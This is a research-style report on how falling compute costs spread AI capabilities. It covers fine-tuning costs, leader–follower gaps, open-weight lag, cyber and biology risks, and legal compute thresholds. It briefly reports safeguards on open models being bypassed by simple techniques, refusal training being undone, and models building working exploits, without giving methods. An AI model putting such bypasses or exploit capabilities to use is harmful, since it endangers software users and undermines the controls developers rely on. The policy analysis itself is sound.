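DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its method, and much of the cheap work that followed was fine-tuning, which costs far less than training a base model. In the Olmo 3 accounts, the last stages of training for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 97,000 H100-hours, or $193,000 at $2 an hour, while its base model took 1.12 million hours, or $2.2 million. Someone who downloaded the base and repeated the last stages would pay 8% of the combined cost of the final runs. The gap in cost is far wider for distilled models,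 such as the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

Fine-tuning results can also make a new method look more effective than it is. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, all started from models whose developers had kept the training data private. If that data included the test questions, rewarding the model for nonsense can raise its score as much as rewarding correct answers. The improvement then comes mostly from what the base model had already learned.

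Anyone who can download a suitable base model can build a reasoning model at this low price. The price excludes the cost of training the base model, and it depends on a richer company releasing that model's weights.

### Experiments at companies that follow the leaders

If followers could skip most of the leaders' experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their compute spending than of the leaders'. Denain and Wu (2026) tested this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using the research and development compute spending that MiniMax and Zhipu AI had to disclose when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the training compute of its released models, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

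| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Other compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Zhipu AI, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Both Chinese companies spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, though Zhipu AI's share was only slightly larger. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, but this understates the share because the calculation still counts the experiments behind those models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

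The share is also a weak test of what copying saves. A follower that halved both its experiments and its final runs would save a great deal, but its share would stay the same. The other spending includes synthetic data and models that the companies never released, as well as experiments. The figures measure money, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so experiments make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

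Still, MiniMax spent about $109 million on compute other than final training runs, and Zhipu AI spent about $189 million. Such spending is what one would expect from companies that have to piece together partial recipes while also trying to improve on them.

Anyone who changes a recipe, even a complete one, still has some tuning to do. Ai2 moved its recipe from 7 to 32 billion parameters quickly, but it still had to test several learning rates at each of the first two post-training stages. Ettinger and colleagues explain that post-training theory is too undeveloped to predict good settings for a new base model. Someone applying Olmo 3's post-training to a different base model would probably have to repeat those tests, but not the thousands of comparisons used to choose the methods.

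### Data, staff and unwritten know-how

In these cases, the savings came more from released data, code and weights than from written descriptions. Ai2 released 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for pre-training, along with the synthetic examples from those 4.9 million AMD hours. A group with only the paper would have to collect and generate all of this data again. The release also includes practice problems for reinforcement learning, mainly in mathematics, code, instruction following and general conversation. A group that wanted its model to operate office software would still have to build its own training environments.

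Code can also contain a lot of know-how. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, the chips that update the model had to wait for other chips to generate answers that averaged over 10,000 tokens. Extensive engineering made this training four times as fast, though the chips that update the model still sat idle about 75% of the time. Ai2 published the code. Without it, a team working from a description of the algorithm could easily have paid several times as much for the same result.

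Other problems come from the machines a group uses, so a recipe helps less with them. One stage of Olmo 3's post-training should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable, and the reinforcement learning run lost at least another day to crashes. Small projects have similar trouble. HarleyCooper (2025), in *nanochat*, spent about $250 on a rebuild that Karpathy had advertised at $100. The uploaded model then produced gibberish because the files that turn text into tokens no longer matched the trained weights.

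Skilled staff can cost more than the final run. The Olmo 3 paper lists 30 core contributors. If each earned $200,000 a year, roughly the top of Epoch AI's range for junior researchers at DeepSeek, they would cost $6 million a year. That is more than twice the $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter model. A group that only wanted to rerun the recipe would need fewer people. But a newcomer that had to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for staff would pay more per person, because junior researchers there earn around $350,000.

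AI agents may reduce the need for staff. In the speedrun experiment, Prime Intellect found its agents very good at testing settings and combining known methods, which is most of what a group following a published recipe needs. They were much worse at finding new ideas, and failed to improve on the baseline when the company required every idea to be original. They also made mistakes that an experienced researcher would avoid, such as rejecting a new method without first adjusting the learning rate. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Those agents ran on models from spring 2026. Newer ones probably need less supervision, but every setting they test still takes chip time.

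## Why wider access need not close the gap with the leaders

Matching GPT-2 now costs about $40, but OpenAI has since released far more capable models. The improvements in algorithms, data and chips that made GPT-2 cheap to match also increase what a large company gets for its money. A small developer can therefore gain one capability after another without getting any closer to the leaders.

### How one improvement has two effects

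Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, made this argument about data. They asked what would happen if AI systems could learn more from the same number of examples. Let f(d) be the performance that a developer gets from an amount of data d, and assume that more data always helps. A more efficient method gives the developer the performance that once took a larger amount, g(d):

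new performance = f(g(d)), where g(d) > d

Because g(d) is larger than d, every developer gets better results from the data it already has. If g has no sudden jumps, a developer with slightly less than d can match the result that previously required d.

Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to money spent on compute:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Suppose that over one year, the number of operations a dollar buys grows 1.5 times, and better methods reach the same performance with a third of the operations. Each dollar then buys as much performance as $4.50 did a year earlier.

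A developer that keeps its budget the same can now reach a level of performance that used to cost 4.5 times as much, which is called the performance effect. The access effect is that a developer that only wants the old performance can get it for 22% of the old price.

### Three developers and Capability X

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a secondary actor and an individual. The secondary actor might be a company that builds AI into its products but doesn't try to advance the frontier. In their example, a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. As efficiency improves, the large investor can afford to, then the secondary actor, and finally the individual.

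To add prices and dates to the example, suppose that X costs $400 million today and that the cost falls 4.5-fold a year, roughly the combined effect of a 3× efficiency gain and Epoch AI's 49% figure for chips.

| Developer | Fixed budget | Time until it can afford X |
|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $100 million | 11 months |
| Secondary actor | $1 million | 4.0 years |
| Individual | $1,000 | 8.6 years |

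By the time the secondary actor reaches X, the large investor's $100 million achieves what would take $40 billion today. That is 100 times what X requires, just as the large investor's budget is 100 times the secondary actor's. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, describes the large investor as having reached a more dangerous Capability Y by then. The date given for the individual is probably too early, because small training runs seem to gain less from new algorithms.

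### Relaxing the assumptions

The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that nobody can use a model they didn't train.

The leaders' budgets have grown rapidly. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and that training costs have risen 3.5× a year. With better chips, a developer on a constant budget gets only about 1.5× as much compute each year as the year before. At those rates, the leaders' compute advantage over that developer grows more than 400-fold in five years, before counting any difference in methods.

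This growth may slow. Part of it came from training runs getting about 1.4× longer each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. Growth would then fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster to compensate. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI points out that this can't continue once they hold a large share of the total, unless chip production accelerates. There was little sign of a slowdown by late 2026, when Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

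If leaders keep their best methods private, newcomers improve more slowly than the model predicts. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much private methods matter. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, progress shared across the industry, the developer's own methods, and features of the individual model.

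Small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match the most efficient developer's results. But at the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance, and private methods mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the minimum compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, with private methods and shared progress contributing about equally. This suggests that secrecy slows newcomers more than it helps leaders pull ahead.

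The compute figures for large closed models are rough outside estimates, though the main results held without them. The study also leaves out reasoning models. It counts the use of stronger models as teachers among a developer's own methods, so Mertens and colleagues may be measuring distillation as well as better algorithms.

Without the last assumption, capabilities spread sooner, because people can pay to use a model they could never afford to train, or run one whose developer has published the weights. Either way, outsiders get only the capabilities of the models they can access, so a leader that keeps its newest model private can stay ahead.

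### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold shortage of compute?

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Better methods help such a company catch up only if they help it more than they help the leaders. If both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

A company with less compute than the leaders could try to invent better methods. Its shortage of compute gives it a reason to, and it loses less if a new method fails in a small training run than in a large one. DeepSeek, for example, has developed several important techniques for saving compute. But testing ideas also takes compute, and the leaders can pay researchers more. Some of the best inventions, such as the Transformer, also save more compute at large scale. Ho therefore expects the leaders to innovate at least as fast as companies with less compute.

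Copying the leaders' methods costs less than developing new ones, but the leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models. Copying also takes time, and if a new training run lasts three months, the leaders have three more months to improve. Ho cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. That is a very indirect measure of what AI companies learn from one another, but it doesn't suggest a tenfold benefit.

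Distillation favours the follower, because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from, but the several-fold saving described earlier is less than tenfold. Ho therefore concludes that companies with so little compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier. A breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that, but reasoning models were invented by OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. The leaders may also pull further ahead by running more copies of their best models to speed up their own research.

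This argument is about who leads, and a company that never leads may still be close behind. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, a developer with constant compute needs about two years to match a model trained with ten times as much. At Scher's catch-up rate of 20× a year, the developer needs nine months.

### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Followers can close the gap when further improvement stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves the result. Pilz and colleagues describe this as a ceiling that weakens the performance effect but leaves the access effect intact, so others keep catching up after the leader stops improving.

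However, a system can become much more valuable even when its test score has little room to rise. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that does each task correctly with probability p. On average, it completes p ÷ (1 − p) tasks before its first error. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to its score but raises that average from 99 tasks to 999, and someone who wants to leave the system unsupervised would pay a lot for that improvement.

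Large firms may also earn more from the same improvement. A 5% rise in use of a service is worth more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand. In stock trading or a lawsuit, the side with a slightly better model can win most of the reward.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of the leaders' advantage even if their spending keeps growing exponentially. They compare a leader with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, and both train on the same kind of data. Their loss follows a scaling law:

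loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is effective compute. Each year it grows 1.4× from better hardware and 2.8× from better algorithms, or 3.9× in total, for both developers. The leader also raises its spending 3.6× a year, so its effective compute grows 14× a year. The difference in loss is

gap = 1070 × (C_meek^(−0.155) − C_leader^(−0.155))

The gap widens at first because the leader's term shrinks faster. It peaks after ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.9) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.6), or about 3.3 years, and then shrinks towards zero, as both terms do. The table applies these formulas over 20 years.

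| Years from start | Leader's budget | Meek developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | $1,000 | 0.01 |

The last budget is close to the world's annual economic output, so spending can't grow for that long. But this limit doesn't help the leader, because slower growth in its spending would shrink the gap. The direction of the change in the gap is more certain than its timing. With the flatter scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the gap would peak after about ten years.

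The real-world evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between the best MMLU-Pro score overall and the best score among models that cost $0.50–1 per million tokens had narrowed a lot, which is good for people who use models. For the comparison relevant to people who train models, they had to use the number of parameters as a stand-in for training compute, and that gap seemed to be constant or growing.

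The theory also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. A model that learns by trial and error, or from data that other models generate, may keep finding new things to learn. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result applies to such models, which now include most of the leading ones.

### Why the choice of measure decides the answer

A small gap in loss can mean a large gap in ability. In the table, after ten years, the leader's model gives the correct next token about 9% more probability than the meek model does. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that difference compounds, making the leader's probability for the whole passage more than 6,000 times higher.

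*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the "meek models" argument holds for some measures of performance but not others. The team includes all three researchers behind the original argument. If a measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, both developers approach that limit and the gap closes. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when performance grows with compute (C) more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow.

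The double logarithm arises because compute grows exponentially. If one developer's compute grows 14× a year and another's grows 3.9×, the logarithms rise along straight lines that keep moving apart. Taking the logarithm again turns the ratio between those lines into a constant difference. The gap between the developers therefore stays constant on any measure that rises linearly with log(log C), and widens on any measure that grows faster than that.

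Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it succeeds at in half of its attempts. They assume that a leader and a developer with a fixed budget both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023, that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, and that the other developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed.

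On their formulas, the leader's horizon at the start of 2030 is about 320 hours, or two months of full-time work, and the fixed-budget developer's is eight hours. Five years later, the horizons are about 60 years and five weeks of full-time work. Although the gap in horizons widens, the gap in success rates on a task that takes a person one hour falls from 13 percentage points to one over the same period. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

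A company that wants to hand over whole projects would then have good reason to pay for the leader's model, but a company that sells help with one-hour tasks would have little. This matters to investors too, because extra spending on compute gives only a temporary advantage wherever customers stop caring about further improvement.

### A fixed danger and a moving lead

The safety dispute is about whether harm depends on reaching a fixed level of ability or on being ahead of other developers. Helping a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon may require only a fixed level. Once a model can do that reliably, a better model adds little to the danger. How soon another developer can afford that capability depends on its cost today, how fast the cost is falling and the developer's own budget, but not on the leader's budget. In the Capability X example, the secondary actor can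 afford it in four years whether the leader is 100 times or 10,000 times richer. The leader's staying ahead doesn't by itself delay that date, though publishing its methods or weights can bring it forward.

A richer leader lengthens the time between X's first appearance and its spread. A leader with $100 million reaches X about three years before the secondary actor, while one with $400 million could train X today and have a four-year head start. Heim and Pilz call this interval a critical period, when governments and developers can prepare, possibly with help from the leader's own models. But the larger budget also makes X appear 11 months sooner, and the head start can be much shorter in practice. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

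Other dangers depend more on who is ahead. Fogelson and colleagues mention how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast the attack is, and how well it can adapt to active defenders. An old model that can break into an undefended network may fail against one that a newer model protects. In those cases a lasting lead could limit the harm, provided the leader uses it for defence and the protection reaches the people at risk.

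## When dangerous capabilities come within reach of more firms and states

A group that wants a dangerous capability can train a model that has it, download one that another developer has released, or pay to use one over the internet. Only the first option depends directly on how much compute is needed to train such a model. In 2026, hacking ability spread mainly through downloads, because a few Chinese companies gave away models that were only months behind the best American ones.

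### Training, downloading and buying access

Training costs the most. Renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $12–16 million on a one-year contract, and the developer also pays for data, staff and failed experiments.

Someone who downloads a model skips all of that but still needs hardware to run it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone need more memory than five Nvidia H200 chips have. Renting a server with eight of them would cost about $24 an hour at $3 per chip, which a small firm or a criminal gang could easily pay. Smaller models run on a good home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models of that size match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

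Buying access to a model takes no special hardware. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that running a model on a long simulated cyberattack for 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. At these prices money hardly limits an attacker, so the seller's controls matter more. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, block requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options, and users can often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

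Falling compute requirements still affect what people can download, because they allow more developers to train a capable model, and any one of them can make it available to everyone by releasing the weights. So the number of groups that can train such a model may matter less than whether any of them releases it.

### How far open-weight models lag

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its general capability index. In May 2026 it put the gap at four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

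Open models lag behind closed ones by nearly twice as long on tests that developers can't easily train for. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so. The most recent gaps were 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions are supposed to be secret. This is probably because some developers train on public test questions or close imitations of them. But part of the difference may be an artefact of how the models are tested. Testers who want to protect private questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up can lower a model's score.

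Results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fit this explanation. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, the public test of fixing software, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tasks differ, so the wider gap isn't all due to the second test being private. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

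The evidence conflicts on whether the lag is shrinking. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that the lag halves from one era of language models to the next. They divided the history of these models into three eras, chose benchmarks that mattered in each, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in early 2023, only in July 2024. An updated DeepSeek-R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5.

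That trend has only three points, and the last depends on which closed model is counted. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests used, and open models took six months to pass it. Using that six-month figure, the time open models took to catch up fell by less than a third between the last two eras. The method also measures how fast others copy a breakthrough, and copying could get faster even if the leaders kept making new breakthroughs.

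More recent figures cover narrower skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported the lag in hacking ability mentioned in the previous section. AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6–10 months through most of 2025 and 4–7 months in mid-2026. These ranges overlap, and the two organisations use different tests, so the cyber lag may have shrunk a little or hardly at all. Either way, defenders can expect less than a year between a hacking capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one.

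### Hacking ability since April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw in software. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. The organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws.

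Within three months, people were claiming that an open model had caught up with Mythos. At the start of July, Sivesind reported that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Mythos at finding software flaws. But an attacker also has to exploit the flaws. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working exploits, CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview and 21% for GLM-5.2. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

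Moonshot's Kimi K3, another open-weight model, came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also completed an attack on a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the attack would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Four closed models on general release had already completed the same attack, the two most capable in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers had turned off those models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Anyone who found a way around the safeguards could therefore have bought this capability before it was available to download.

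Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and found that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete exploits without help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. They accept that the model can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has a commercial interest in such findings, but CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

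Other tests show that the match is incomplete. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's lag of six to seven months also suggests an incomplete match, because counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. These results suggest that an open model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits within about four months, but had not matched it across the wider range of skills that an attack requires.

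A model that only partly matches the leading ones can still do damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What GLM-5.3 cost to build

Z.AI does not appear to have disclosed how much compute it used to train GLM-5.3. Epoch AI estimates that the company's December 2025 model, GLM-4.7, took 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GLM-5.3 probably took more, but even five times as much would be 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a twentieth of Epoch AI's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

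GLM-5.3 also uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so Z.AI must have improved the model through further training and other changes. The improvement took about two months. Another company with good post-training methods could in principle start from the published GLM-5.2 weights and do something similar, at a fraction of the cost of training a whole model.

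Z.AI is poorer than its American rivals but not small. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, less than the $216 million it spent on research and development compute in the year to mid-2025. By July 2026 its market value was about $65 billion. Its success is evidence that a well-funded follower can come close to a dangerous frontier capability within months, but not that a university group or a poor state could do so.

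### How many developers train at large scale

Epoch AI has the best available count of models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By mid-2025 its search had found 33, from 12 developers in four countries. The table sorts the developers by the year their first such model came out.

| Period | New developers | Total developers | Total countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, Google, Inflection | 3 | 1 |
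| 2024 | Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral (France), Aramco (Saudi Arabia), Zhipu AI and ByteDance (China) | 11 | 4 |
| First half of 2025 | Huawei (China) | 12 | 4 |

Alibaba probably became the thirteenth developer to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, for which Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The totals could easily be wrong by several developers. Epoch AI listed 22 more models that might have passed 10²⁵, and some of the models it counted only just reached that level. Aramco's single model, the only reason Saudi Arabia is in the table, took an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵. Where Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

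Many companies and most governments could afford $16 million for chips, but more than two years after GPT-4, only about a dozen developers had trained a model at this scale. The price of compute can't be the only obstacle. Some groups probably lack the engineers, the data or a large enough supply of chips. Others have little reason to train a model when they can download a good one.

A count limited to training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP also misses some of the most capable newcomers, which is a problem for laws that rely on that threshold. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the best open-weight models with known compute were trained with only 4–6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index in January 2026. Grok 4 had scored 147 half a year earlier with perhaps 86 times as much compute, and the original GPT-4 scored 126 with almost four times as much. The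 comparison with GPT-4 is safer because Grok 4's compute estimate is speculative and the model may have used compute inefficiently.

Adding DeepSeek and Moonshot to the table would add two developers but no new countries. Every model to lead Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. So far, training has spread to a few more well-funded companies, mostly in the United States and China, rather than to dozens of states.

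Chip controls are one reason it may stay that way. Chinese developers had been able to avoid American export limits by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely. If that happened, open-weight models would probably fall further behind, because the strongest ones come from Chinese companies. The rule does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

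### Specialised biology models

Some models built for biology need so little compute that chip controls could hardly stop anyone from training them. The protein-structure model RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, roughly 7,000 times less than 10²⁵. At the one-year rental prices given above, a run of that size on H100s would cost about $2,000. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, it found none in biology.

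RoseTTAFold is a tool for ordinary research, and a biology model isn't dangerous just because it takes little compute to train. But when training takes little compute, access to compute is a poor guide to who could build a harmful model. Suitable data and specialist knowledge are more likely to be the limits, as they were for the groups that tried to match AlphaFold 2. Turning a model's output into a physical organism then requires laboratory skill, and cheaper chips don't make that skill easier to acquire.

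General language models raise a different concern, because they can explain biology to people with no training in it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker but does not measure how much the model would help someone.

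### A forecast of cheap expert advice

One forecast applies the argument from falling costs to biological weapons. It assumes that past groups that tried to make such weapons had money but lacked expertise, so a cheap model with expert scientific knowledge would remove their main obstacle. It predicts that a leading company will be able to afford to train such a model in the early 2030s, and that the training cost will fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade.

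The forecast draws on the history of encryption. Researchers published the RSA method for encrypting messages in the late 1970s, but ordinary computers were too slow to use it comfortably until the early 1990s. Once computers were fast enough, governments could no longer control who had strong encryption. AI is a good parallel in its public methods and the falling cost of computing. However, encryption mostly protects people from attack, so a society can tolerate its spread much more easily than the spread of a weapon.

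The prediction starts from Barnett and Besiroglu's 2023 estimate that a model would need about 10³⁵ FLOP to match human scientific reasoning. They asked how much text a judge would need to tell a model's scientific writing from a person's. The judge needs more text as the model gets closer to the statistics of human text, just as it takes far more flips to detect a coin that lands heads 51% of the time than one that lands heads 60% of the time. They then used a scaling law to estimate the compute at which the model's writing becomes practically impossible to tell from a person's.

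If a model did need 10³⁵ FLOP, the predicted prices would be much too low. At $2 per chip-hour and half an H100's rated speed, that much compute would cost about $110 quadrillion today. The forecast limits future gains to 250-fold from hardware and 10,000-fold from algorithms, which together would cut the cost to $45 billion. Even with chips that cost only $5,000, last five years and have no running costs, the total would be around $2.6 billion.

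But 10³⁵ is almost certainly far more than a useful scientific adviser needs. It is 200 million times Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, the largest in its May 2026 data. In CAISI's tests that year, GLM-5.2 answered 91% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 96%. Leading models have also proved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Models can do all this without writing papers that a judge could never distinguish from a human's. The 10³⁵ figure is also an estimate for training on text alone, while current models learn much of their reasoning by trial and error.

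If 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough instead, the compute would cost about $560 million today at the same chip prices. If that cost fell 4.5-fold a year, as in the earlier Capability X example, it would reach $5 million in just over three years, well before the end of the 2030s. This date is also uncertain, because data and staff would add to the cost, and good exam results don't prove that a model can guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work. Still, the forecast's dates for cheap expert advice are more likely to be too late than too early.

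The forecast also includes a scenario in which thieves steal a dangerous biology model from a poorly protected startup in 2035 and copies spread across the internet. Hacking capabilities spread without theft, because cheaper training helped Z.AI build a model close to the one that Anthropic had restricted four months earlier, and Z.AI then published the weights.

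## How fixed compute thresholds go out of date, and how they could be updated

A fixed compute threshold can become too high for one purpose while becoming too low for another. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking in CAISI's tests, but it probably doesn't count as a frontier model under California's AI safety law. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and even a generous estimate puts GLM-5.3 at about a fifth of that. At the same time, more and more unremarkable models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold that EU legislators agreed on in 2023.

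### Thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", such as assessing and reducing large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission, acting on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, can also add a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

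American state laws use training compute to define which models they cover. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report and tell the state about safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

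New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, as similar. The Illinois law adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three as one family of laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

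The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more compute than that. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An export rule from Biden's last days in office also used 10²⁶, and the Trump administration dropped that rule too.

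### Dangerous models below the threshold

Suppose that the first model with some dangerous capability takes C FLOP to train, that the law applies above T, and that the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of r each year. A developer can then build a model with the same capability without exceeding the threshold after

years = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(r)

The table applies this to a capability that first appears at 10²⁷ FLOP.

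| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until below 10²⁶ | Years until below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 |

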